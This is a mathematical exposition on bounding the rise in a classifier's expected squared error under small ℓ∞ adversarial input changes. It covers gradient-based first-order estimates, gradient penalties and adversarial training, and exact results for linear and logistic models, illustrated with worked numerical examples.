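# Bounds on the Rise in a Classifier's Expected Squared Error under Small Adversarial Input Changes

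## Squared error, worst-case input changes and the quantity to be bounded

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the classifier do worse on it. The quantity to be bounded is the most that the classifier's expected squared error can rise when an adversary may change each coordinate of the input by at most a small amount ε.

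Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that for every image they tried, they could compute a barely visible change that made a deep network misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the networks' nearly linear behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputed that explanation because networks are less linear along adversarial directions than along random ones. A decade of work on defences has reduced the problem but not removed it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 98 defended models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The most robust of them labels 93.6% of the unchanged photographs correctly and 75.28% of the attacked ones.

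### Squared error and its ceiling

In a problem with two labels, the label y is coded as 0 or 1, and f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label 1. The squared error is (f(x) − y)². If f(x) = 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 when the label is 1 and 0.64 when the label is 0. The residual r is the difference f(x) − y on the unchanged input, which here is −0.2 for label 1 and 0.8 for label 0.

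With K labels, f(x) is a vector of K probabilities that sum to 1, and y is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place of the true label and 0 everywhere else. The squared error, known in forecasting as the Brier score, is the squared distance ‖f(x) − y‖₂². If the classifier gives three labels the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first label is the true one, the residual f(x) − y is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the squared error is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14.

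Conventions for squared error differ by constant factors, so readers need to know which one a paper uses. One-hot coding doubles the error in a two-label problem. For example, the output (0.8, 0.2) against the target (1, 0) gives 0.08, while the single-probability version gives 0.04. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) divides by the number of classes. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses a top-label version, which compares the probability of the predicted label with 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if wrong.

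Squared error is bounded when the outputs are probabilities. For a single probability it is at most 1, since f(x) and y both lie between 0 and 1. For one-hot labels it is at most 2. If p is the probability on the true label, that label contributes (1 − p)² to the error. The other probabilities sum to 1 − p, so their squares sum to at most (1 − p)², and the total is at most 2(1 − p)². The error reaches 2 only when the classifier puts all its probability on one wrong label.

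The one-hot squared error is at most 2, whereas cross-entropy, the more common loss for training classifiers, has no upper bound. Cross-entropy equals −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the true label, so it is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 9.2 when p is 0.0001.

### Why this error is worth bounding

The squared error is a smooth function of the classifier's output. For a single probability, its first derivative is 2r, where r is the output minus the true label, and its second derivative is the constant 2. Any roughness in the error as a function of the input therefore comes from the classifier. The error rate stays flat until the predicted label flips and then jumps, so its gradient can't be used to bound its rise.

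It also measures accuracy and calibration together. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: among the inputs to which a calibrated classifier gives 80%, about 80% have the label in question. Suppose the label is 1 with true probability π at some input and the classifier says q. The expected squared error there is (q − π)² + π(1 − π). The second term is out of the classifier's hands, and the first is smallest when q = π, so honest probabilities minimise the score. (Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.)

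An adversary can exploit the part of squared error that the error rate does not measure. Emde and colleagues attacked a ResNet50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet photographs, using only input changes that left every predicted label the same. When each coordinate could change by up to 2/255 of the pixel range, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.70% to 47.23%. This gap is a measure of calibration error and does not convert directly into squared error. Accuracy did not change, so someone monitoring only the error rate would not have noticed the attack. An upper bound on squared error limits both this kind of harm and the error rate.

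Finally, some people train classifiers on squared error. Hui and Belkin retrained standard networks for text, speech and images with squared error in place of cross-entropy, and accuracy was equal or better in 22 of 28 tasks. The clearest drop was on ImageNet with EfficientNet, where accuracy was 74.6% with squared error and 77.0% with cross-entropy. They had to remove the softmax, the final layer that turns raw scores into probabilities, because it seemed to impede training. Their networks' outputs are therefore not probabilities, and the ceiling of 2 does not apply to them. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) similarly concludes from a theoretical analysis that, with the softmax in place, learning is slower with squared error than with cross-entropy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also uses squared error to train language models, with a reward that combines correctness with a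 Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence.

### The allowed changes and the two risks

The adversary adds a change δ to the input x. The ℓ∞ norm of δ, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value of its coordinates, and the adversary must keep ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The allowed inputs x + δ form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. This ball is a box, because each coordinate ranges independently over an interval of width 2ε.

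The usual radius for small photographs is 8/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so the adversary can shift every value by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range. RobustBench, the public ranking from which Bunzel took the 98 models, uses this radius for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues limited each coordinate separately because an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to smaller changes. The usual radius is eight times that threshold and is now mostly a convention that keeps results comparable.

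Small changes to each coordinate can add up to a large change overall. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates. A corner of the box is therefore at a Euclidean distance of (8/255)√3072 ≈ 1.74 from the centre, more than three times the radius of 0.5 that RobustBench uses when it limits Euclidean distance. In real images, a colour value already at 0 cannot go lower. This restriction only removes options from the adversary, so an upper bound computed over the whole box still holds.

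The standard risk R is the expected squared error on unchanged inputs, and the adversarial risk R_ε is the expected value of the worst squared error within the box:

R = E[ ‖f(x) − y‖₂² ]

R_ε = E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − y‖₂² ]

The expectation E averages over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, define both risks this way for linear regression. The label y stays fixed when the input changes, although other definitions let y change with the input. The quantity to be bounded is the risk increase, R_ε − R, which is never negative because δ = 0 is always allowed.

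The maximum is inside the expectation because the adversary sees each input and its label before choosing δ. If it were outside, the adversary would be weaker, because it would have to apply the same change to every input. Suppose half the inputs have label 1 and output 0.8, the other half have label 0 and output 0.2, and the adversary can push any output up or down by 0.1. R is then 0.04. An adversary that chooses δ separately for each input pushes the first group down to 0.7 and the second up to 0.3, which gives a squared error of 0.09 for every input and a risk increase of 0.05. If a single change lowers all the outputs, the first group's error rises to 0.09 but the second group's falls to 0.01, so the average is 0.05, an increase of 0.01.

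R_ε cannot exceed the maximum possible squared error, so the risk increase is at most 1 − R for a single probability and 2 − R for one-hot labels. If R = 0.1 with one-hot labels, a bound of 1.9 or more on the risk increase adds no information. Running an attack gives a lower limit on R_ε. The attack may not find the worst δ for each input, so the average squared error after the attack estimates a quantity no larger than R_ε.

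### The gradient and Hölder's inequality

Finding the worst δ exactly is hard for a neural network but easy for a linear function, and the gradient gives a linear approximation of the squared error near x. Each component g_i of the gradient g with respect to the input is the rate at which the error rises as x_i increases and the other coordinates stay fixed. For a small enough change δ, the error rises by roughly g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, where d is the number of coordinates.

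How large can g·δ get inside the box? Hölder's inequality answers this. For two vectors a and b, and exponents p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

|a·b| ≤ ‖a‖_p ‖b‖_q,

where ‖a‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of the |a_i|^p. In words, the product of two vectors is no larger than the size of one times the size of the other, provided the two measures of size form a matching pair. The familiar pair is p = q = 2, ordinary length on both sides. The pair needed here is 1 and ∞, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖b‖∞ is the largest of them. This case takes one line to prove, since each |δ_i| is at most ε:

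g·δ ≤ |g₁||δ₁| + … + |g_d||δ_d| ≤ ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁.

The adversary can reach this limit by setting δ = ε sign(g), which moves each coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its slope. Every term then equals ε|g_i|, so the maximum of g·δ over the box is exactly ε‖g‖₁. The quantity ‖g‖₁ is called the dual norm of g for the ℓ∞ ball, meaning the largest value of g·δ over the ball of radius 1. Goodfellow and colleagues used this choice of δ as an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which requires only one gradient computation per input.

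For example, let g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1. The best choice is δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which gives g·δ = 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08, or ε‖g‖₁ = 0.1 × 0.8. A change in the direction of the gradient, scaled to fit the box, is (0.1, −0.04, 0.02) and yields only 0.06. The box limits each coordinate separately, so changing one by the full ε leaves just as much room to change the others. The best δ therefore uses the full ε even in coordinates where the slope is slight. In an image with thousands of coordinates, these slight contributions can make up most of the total.

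### Why random noise does far less

Suppose instead that the signs are random and every coordinate still moves by the full 0.1. The example then has eight equally likely sign patterns, which give g·δ values of ±0.08, ±0.06, ±0.04 and ±0.02. One of the eight matches the adversary's choice, and the average of g·δ over all eight is zero. In general, the typical (root-mean-square) size of g·δ is ε‖g‖₂ under random signs, compared with ε‖g‖₁ for the adversary. The ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is 1 if only one coordinate of g is nonzero and √d if all d coordinates have the same nonzero magnitude. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

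The difference is even larger in expected squared error, because the positive and negative values of g·δ cancel when averaged over the noise. For a classifier whose output is linear near x, with slopes 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and a residual of 0.2, changing each coordinate by ε = 0.1 with a random sign adds ε²(0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.003 to the expected squared error. The adversary moves the output by 0.08 in the harmful direction, which adds 0.28² − 0.2² ≈ 0.038, nearly thirteen times as much even with only three coordinates.

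Theory for label changes gives a similar ratio. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) compares the smallest worst-case change that flips a linear classifier's label with the amount of uniform noise, drawn from the same kind of box, that flips it with some small fixed probability. For weights w, the noise must be larger by a factor of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, about 0.8√d when w points in a random direction. The worst-case change loses this advantage if the classifier depends on only one coordinate. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) had already shown a factor of about √d for Euclidean distance, including for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary curves only slightly.

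The early experiments measured error rates. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the two networks misclassify every training image. But Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either network, and noise of size 0.3 caused error rates of only 5% and 4.3%.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial changes during training. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of images attacked with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. The error rate on such images was 86.2% after training with random shifts of ±ε on each pixel, 90.4% after training with uniform noise between −ε and ε, and 17.9% after training on adversarial examples.

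## The first-order estimate from the loss gradient

For a classifier with one output, the risk increases by roughly 2ε times the average of |r|‖∇f‖₁, where |r| is the size of the residual and ‖∇f‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the output's gradient. An adversary gains most on inputs where the output is both wrong and sensitive to small changes.

### Deriving the estimate

The squared error at x is r², so its derivative with respect to x_i is 2r ∂f/∂x_i, and the whole gradient is g = 2r∇f. The tangent plane at x replaces the error at x + δ with

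r² + 2r ∇f·δ.

Hölder's inequality bounds the second term by ε‖g‖₁ = 2ε|r|‖∇f‖₁ inside the box. The adversary reaches this bound with the sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues, δ = ε sign(r∇f), which lowers the output when the label is 1 and raises it when the label is 0.

For a classifier with K outputs, let J be the matrix whose row k is the gradient of f_k. The squared error changes with x_i at the rate 2(r₁ ∂f₁/∂x_i + … + r_K ∂f_K/∂x_i), so its gradient is 2Jᵀr, and the tangent plane rises by at most 2ε‖Jᵀr‖₁.

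For example, suppose the three-label classifier with residual r = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and squared error 0.14 has only two input coordinates, and its outputs have gradients (1, −1), (−2, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). These gradients sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Then Jᵀr = (−0.6, 0.45), so ‖Jᵀr‖₁ = 1.05, and for ε = 0.01 the predicted increase is 2 × 0.01 × 1.05 = 0.021. Summing |r_k|‖∇f_k‖₁ over the outputs would instead give 1.25, which is larger because it lets the adversary choose a different δ for each output.

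The adversary does choose a different δ for each input, so the estimate for the whole distribution is the average of these maxima:

R_ε − R ≈ 2ε E‖Jᵀr‖₁, or 2ε E[|r|‖∇f‖₁] for one output.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states the general lemma. For any differentiable loss and any norm that limits the adversary, the adversary can raise the loss, to first order, by at most ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. If the limit is on Euclidean distance, for instance, ‖∇f‖₂ replaces ‖∇f‖₁. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) gives the δ that achieves this maximum for every ℓp norm. Its i-th coordinate has size ε(|g_i|/‖g‖_q)^{1/(p−1)}, where g is the loss gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1. As p grows, the exponent goes to zero, so the size of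 every coordinate with a nonzero gradient approaches ε.

Most published experiments measure cross-entropy, so it is useful to convert their results to squared error. Suppose there are two labels and the classifier gives the true one probability p. To first order, cross-entropy rises by ε‖∇p‖₁/p and squared error rises by 2ε(1 − p)‖∇p‖₁, which is 2p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is at most one half, and it is about 0.02 when p is 0.01. The first-order rise can therefore be large in cross-entropy but small in squared error, especially on inputs that the classifier already gets badly wrong.

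Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, prove that the adversarial risk equals R + ε E‖g‖₁ plus a remainder that shrinks faster than ε, if the loss is differentiable in the input, its gradient is uniformly continuous, and E‖g‖₁ is finite. Uniform continuity means that the gradient's change can be kept below any chosen level by keeping the input change below some threshold, and that the same threshold works at every input. Networks built from ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, do not meet this condition because their gradients jump.

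Even where the conditions hold, the theorem gives no radius below which the remainder is negligible. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may dominate for changes of finite size. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that images and their fast-gradient-sign versions lay in different linear regions of the network, so the gradient had changed between the two. The formula is an approximation, not a bound, and the true increase can be larger or smaller.

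### Linearising the output instead of the loss

The estimate above flattens both the network and the square. Only the network is hard to handle, so one can linearise f alone and keep the square exact. For a single output, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f·δ, and inside the box ∇f·δ takes every value between −s and s, where s = ε‖∇f‖₁. The adversary pushes the output away from the label by the full s. The squared error becomes (|r| + s)², and the predicted increase is

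2ε|r|‖∇f‖₁ + ε²‖∇f‖₁².

Suppose that y = 1, f(x) = 0.7, ‖∇f‖₁ = 5 and ε = 8/255. Then |r| = 0.3 and s ≈ 0.157. Linearising the loss predicts an increase of 2 × 0.3 × 0.157 ≈ 0.094. Linearising the output adds 0.157² ≈ 0.025, for a total of about 0.119. The squared error starts at 0.09, so it more than doubles, although the output falls only to 0.543 and the predicted label does not change. If the output were linear across the box, 0.119 would be exact and 0.094 would be about a fifth too low, so linearising the loss does not give an upper bound even when the output is linear.

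The two predictions differ most on inputs that the classifier gets right. The quadratic term is larger than the linear one whenever |r| is below s/2, which is 0.078 in this example. At r = 0 the linear term is zero, but the quadratic term still adds 0.025. The squared error is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, but any change in the output increases it. If a classifier fits its training data perfectly, its first-order estimate on those data is therefore zero, however steeply its outputs change with the input.

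Second derivatives show what each method leaves out. The matrix of second derivatives of the squared error with respect to the input is

2JᵀJ + 2(r₁∇²f₁ + … + r_K∇²f_K).

Linearising the output keeps 2JᵀJ, which comes from the square, and drops the term that comes from the network's curvature. Linearising the loss drops both. Lyu and colleagues made a related expansion for Euclidean changes and obtained a second-order term of (ε²/2)‖g‖₂² by replacing the part of the curvature that comes from the loss function with the product of the gradient with itself. This replacement is exact for cross-entropy, since the second derivative of −log p is 1/p², the square of the first. For squared error it fails at r = 0, where the term matters most, because the gradient is zero there but the second derivative of the square is still 2.

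A zero gradient can make a network look more robust than it is. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities and divides the raw scores by a constant, here 50, during training only. At test time the outputs were so close to 0 and 1 that the cross-entropy gradients vanished numerically. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method therefore usually returned the original image, and the network looked robust. It no longer did when Ross and Doshi-Velez attacked it with adversarial examples generated from other networks. The same can happen with squared error, whose gradient also contains the residual as a factor.

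With several outputs, the linearised error is ‖r + Jδ‖₂², and its increase is at most 2ε‖Jᵀr‖₁ plus the largest value of ‖Jδ‖₂² in the box. In the terms of *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), that largest value is ε² times the square of J's operator norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. Computing this norm is NP-hard, which means there is no known efficient method that works for every matrix. A simple upper bound on the largest value is ε²(‖∇f₁‖₁² + … + ‖∇f_K‖₁²). In the three-label example this bound is 0.00125, and the true maximum is 0.00105. The resulting upper limit on the linearised increase is 0.02225, and the exact increase is 0.02205.

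### Hölder's inequality across the data distribution

The estimate 2ε E[|r|‖∇f‖₁] requires the residual and the gradient at the same inputs. Often one knows only a summary of each, such as the standard risk from a labelled test set and the typical gradient norm from unlabelled data. A second application of Hölder's inequality separates them. This time it applies to averages over the distribution, where the first application was to sums over coordinates:

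E[|r|‖∇f‖₁] ≤ (E|r|^p)^{1/p} (E‖∇f‖₁^q)^{1/q}, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

This p is unrelated to the norm that limits the adversary. It can take any value from 1 to ∞, and different choices require different information about the classifier.

The choice p = 2 brings in the standard risk, because E|r|² is R itself. Writing G for the root-mean-square gradient norm, √(E‖∇f‖₁²), the first-order estimate is at most 2ε√R G. If R = 0.04 and G = 5, the estimate at ε = 8/255 cannot exceed about 0.063. The quadratic term from the linearised output averages to ε²G², and the two pieces form a perfect square, so that for linearised outputs

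√R_ε ≤ √R + εG.

The root-mean-square error thus rises by at most εG. For K outputs, the same inequality holds with ‖∇f₁‖₁² + … + ‖∇f_K‖₁² in place of ‖∇f‖₁² in the definition of G.

At p = ∞, the first factor is the largest residual, which cannot exceed 1 when the output is a probability. The first-order estimate is then at most 2ε E‖∇f‖₁. This version requires no labels, and it depends on the average gradient norm, so a few very steep inputs affect it less than they affect G. On the other hand, it treats every input as if the classifier were completely wrong about it. If the typical residual is 0.1, the resulting limit is about ten times too high. (The opposite extreme, p = 1, pairs the average residual with the steepest gradient anywhere, which is seldom known.)

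How much the separation loosens the bound depends on how residuals and gradients are paired across inputs. Suppose that |r| is 0.1 for half the inputs and 0.5 for the other half, and that ‖∇f‖₁ is 1 for half and 5 for the other half. These values determine R = 0.13 and every bound above, but the residuals and gradients can still be paired in two ways.

| | Large residuals with large gradients | Large residuals with small gradients |
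|---|---|---|
| True average of residual × gradient norm | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Bound with p = 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Bound with p = ∞, largest residual known to be 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bound with p = ∞, residual known only to be at most 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Product of the two averages (not a bound) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When large residuals are matched with large gradients, the p = 2 bound equals the first-order increase, because the gradient norm in this example is then always ten times the residual. With the opposite matching, the bound is 2.6 times the first-order increase. At ε = 8/255, the first-order increases are 0.082 and 0.031 respectively, and the bound is 0.082 for both. Multiplying the average residual by the average gradient norm gives 0.9, which is lower than the average product of the two in the first matching.

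Real classifiers can show both patterns. An output near 0 or 1 usually has a small gradient, since the final layer compresses extreme scores. When the classifier is confident and correct, the residual is also small, which helps keep the p = 2 bound tight. When it is confident but wrong, the residual is large despite the small gradient, and the bound can be far too high.

Hölder's inequality across the distribution also covers a stronger adversary, which may move some inputs by more than ε as long as the root-mean-square size of the changes stays within ε. The first-order increase is then ε√(E‖g‖₁²) instead of ε E‖g‖₁, and the adversary achieves it by moving each input in proportion to its gradient norm. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) studies shared budgets of this kind. It also uses Hölder's inequality for the upper limit and constructs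 a rearrangement of the distribution that attains it. In the table's first column, ‖g‖₁ is 0.2 for half the inputs and 5 for the rest, so the increase per unit of ε is 3.54 with a shared budget and 2.6 with separate limits.

### Gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training

If the gradient norm predicts the damage, one can train a network to keep it small. To first order, adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method already does this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the loss L(x) on the original input and the loss on the attacked one. Replacing the attacked loss with its tangent-plane value gives

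½L(x) + ½(L(x) + ε‖g‖₁) = L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁.

The mixture therefore matches ordinary training with a penalty of ε/2 times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. For squared error with one output, the objective is r² + ε|r|‖∇f‖₁. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this correspondence for a general norm.

The two methods also change the network's weights in the same way, to first order. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the derivative of the sign function is either zero or undefined, so their training cannot take into account how the adversary would respond to new weights. This makes no difference at first order, because differentiating ε‖g‖₁ with respect to the weights gives the same result as holding δ fixed at ε sign(g) and differentiating g·δ.

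The penalty is older than adversarial examples. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) added to the usual training error a term that depends on the network's derivatives, so that small changes in the input would not change the outputs. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute a network's derivatives, and penalising a derivative requires a second pass. They wanted to improve accuracy on new data. Their loss was quadratic, as Ross and Doshi-Velez point out, so the original method used squared error. Later work on adversarial examples applied the penalty to cross-entropy.

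Versions of the penalty differ in norm and power. Ross and Doshi-Velez used the squared Euclidean norm of the cross-entropy gradient. The corresponding term for squared error is 4r²‖∇f‖₂², which decreases faster than |r|‖∇f‖₁ as the residual shrinks. Lyu and colleagues derived the ℓ1 penalty from the adversary's maximisation problem but mainly tested the Euclidean version. They considered the ℓ1 penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions in input space alike. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, started from a softened form of the worst case. In the limit they obtained a gradient-norm penalty, a variance penalty or a blend of the two, depending on how they scaled the softening against the radius.

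Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the correspondence by training convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. Networks trained with an ℓ1 gradient penalty and networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks had almost the same accuracy, average gradient norm and vulnerability at each ε. The ℓ2 penalty gave nearly the same curves after rescaling, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were almost proportional across the networks. The choice of norm, which had concerned Lyu and colleagues, therefore made little difference in this setting. The derivation also covers squared error, but the experiment measured only networks trained with cross-entropy.

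Adversarial training and the gradient penalty give different results at larger radii. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks on MNIST, house numbers and letters in various typefaces, using ε = 0.3 for adversarial training. Against examples made to fool other networks, adversarial training was sometimes slightly more accurate up to that radius, and the gradient penalty was generally more accurate beyond it. The two kinds of network also failed on different examples. These differences may arise partly because the penalty uses the squared Euclidean norm, which is not the exact counterpart of the sign attack. A radius of 0.3 is also far too large to expect the first-order agreement between the methods to hold.

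Both methods protect poorly against attacks that take many steps. Roth and colleagues explain this through the operator norm of J. The loss gradient depends on the current residual and may not point in the direction that moves the outputs furthest. An iterative attack approaches that direction by alternately applying J and its transpose. Roth and colleagues proved that training against such an attack is equivalent to penalising the operator norm, if the attack maximises the distance between the original and attacked outputs and the network is linear throughout the ball. The outputs in their result are the raw scores before the softmax. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with cross-entropy and a Euclidean version of the penalty were as accurate under attack as adversarially trained ones. When r = 0, the linearised squared error is the square of their attack's objective, and a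 penalty on the loss gradient has no effect.

Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) addressed that case more directly in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*. They observed that, with a quadratic loss, the double-backpropagation penalty contains the error vector as a factor, so it has almost no effect once the classifier fits well. They therefore dropped that factor and penalised ‖∇f₁‖₁ + … + ‖∇f_K‖₁. For a single output, this is the quantity in the p = ∞ bound.

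Seck and colleagues measured accuracy on MNIST under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 50 increased accuracy from 22.6% to 45.1% in one network, from 3.2% to 6.4% in a second and from 13.7% to 29.9% in a third, with almost no change on clean images. The networks remained far from robust, even against this one-step attack. A penalty at the training points restricts the slope only there, so the network can still become steep a short distance away. Seck and colleagues got better results by also generating adversarial examples during training and penalising the slope at those points. In the third network, adversarial training alone gave 95.5% accuracy under attack. Adding the penalty raised this to 97.3% at the best weight but lowered it to 94.7% at a weight of 1,000.

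## Linear models, where the increase can be computed exactly

A linear model multiplies each input coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is x·β = x₁β₁ + … + x_dβ_d. The gradient of this prediction is the weight vector β at every input. Linearising the output therefore changes nothing, and the formula that only approximates a network's error is exact for a linear model at any radius. Ribeiro and Schön state it for linear regression:

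R_ε = E(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖₁)².

The proof is the same as for linearised outputs, except that every step is exact. A perturbation δ changes the residual r = x·β − y by δ·β, which by Hölder's inequality is at most ε‖β‖₁ in absolute value. The sign step reaches this bound in either direction, so the largest squared error is (|r| + ε‖β‖₁)², and averaging over inputs and labels gives the identity. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the same identity for any norm used to limit the adversary, with the dual norm (‖β‖₂ for Euclidean distance) in place of ‖β‖₁.

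The proof assumes nothing about the data except that R is finite. The label y can be any real number, as in regression, or 0 or 1, as in a classifier fitted by least squares. In both cases the predictions can fall outside the interval from 0 to 1, so the squared error has no upper bound.

A logistic classifier outputs probabilities, and its worst-case squared error can also be computed exactly. It passes a linear score z = x·w through the increasing function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The adversary can move the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, and moving it away from the label always raises the squared error. Shifting every score by ε‖w‖₁ away from its label therefore gives the worst-case error. For example, if the label is 1, z = 2 and ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73 and the squared error rises from 0.014 to 0.072. The expansion that follows, however, requires the prediction itself to be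 linear.

### Bounds from the standard risk and the weights

Expanding the square gives three terms:

R_ε = R + 2ε‖β‖₁E|r| + ε²‖β‖₁².

The middle term is the first-order estimate of the risk increase, and the last term is what that estimate leaves out. The middle term depends on the mean absolute residual E|r|, which the standard risk does not determine. It is never negative, though, so dropping it gives a lower bound on R_ε. The upper bound comes from Jensen's inequality, which in this case means that the square of an average is at most the average of the square. Hence (E|r|)² ≤ E(r²) = R, the middle term is at most 2ε‖β‖₁√R, and the three terms add up to at most a perfect square:

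R + ε²‖β‖₁² ≤ R_ε ≤ (√R + ε‖β‖₁)².

Since (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) for any two numbers, the upper bound is at most twice the lower one. The standard risk and the weights therefore determine the adversarial risk to within a factor of 2. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower is largest, at 2, when √R = ε‖β‖₁, and it approaches 1 as either quantity becomes much larger than the other.

Where R_ε falls between the two bounds depends on how evenly the errors are spread over the inputs. If |r| is the same for every input, E|r| equals √R and R_ε equals the upper bound. If 1% of inputs have a residual of 1 and the rest have a residual of 0, √R is 0.1 but E|r| is only 0.01, so R_ε lies near the lower bound. If the residuals are Gaussian with mean zero, E|r| = √(2/π)√R ≈ 0.80√R, so R_ε lies about four fifths of the way from the lower bound to the upper bound.

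### A small standard risk with a large increase

Ribeiro and Schön illustrate the bounds with a model that combines many weak features. The label y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Given y, each of the m features is an independent Gaussian with mean y/√m and standard deviation 1/√m. The model gives every feature the weight 1/√m, so its prediction is y plus noise of variance 1/m. Its expected squared error R is therefore 1/m, which is very close to the best that any linear model can do. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is m × 1/√m = √m.

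With m = 100, R is 0.01 and ‖β‖₁ is 10. The residuals are Gaussian, so E|r| ≈ 0.080, and all the quantities follow:

| ε | Lower bound | R plus the first-order increase | Exact R_ε | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0101 | 0.0116 | 0.0117 | 0.0121 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.21 |

At ε = 0.1, the squared error is 117 times its value on unchanged inputs. The first-order estimate of the increase is 0.16, but the true increase is 1.16. The estimate is good at ε = 0.001, but the quadratic term is larger than the linear one when ε‖β‖₁ exceeds 2E|r|, which happens here at ε ≈ 0.016. This crossover radius shrinks as the model's fit improves.

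On unchanged inputs, the model accounts for 99% of the variance of y. Each feature alone predicts y poorly, because its noise is as large as the shift produced by a one-unit change in y. Averaging over 100 features cancels most of this noise, which is independent across features, but it does not cancel the adversary's changes, because they all push the prediction in the same direction. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can shift every feature by as much as a one-unit change in y would.

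Two models with the same standard risk can have very different adversarial risks. Suppose instead that the model has one feature, equal to y plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, and gives it a weight of 1. R is again 0.01, but ‖β‖₁ is 1, and R_ε at ε = 0.1 is 0.036 instead of 1.17. Comparing the squared error of the two models on a clean test set would not reveal this difference.

### When the upper bound is the exact worst case

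The upper bound (√R + ε‖β‖₁)² is also the exact worst case for an adversary with a shared budget, which limits only the root-mean-square size of the changes to ε. Let t(x, y) be the largest change to any coordinate of a given input. The worst expected squared error for that choice is E(|r| + t‖β‖₁)², and the triangle inequality for root-mean-square averages gives

√E(|r| + t‖β‖₁)² ≤ √(E r²) + ‖β‖₁√(E t²) ≤ √R + ε‖β‖₁.

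Both inequalities become equalities when t = ε|r|/√R. The adversary therefore does best by moving each input in proportion to the model's error on it, so inputs that the model predicts perfectly do not move.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved this identity in terms of distributions. Their adversary can replace the training data with any distribution close to it in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If the average squared distance moved is limited to ε², this is the root-mean-square budget. They used the identity to reinterpret the square-root lasso, an existing method that chooses β to minimise √R + λ‖β‖₁ on the training data. In this interpretation, the penalty weight λ is the adversary's radius ε.

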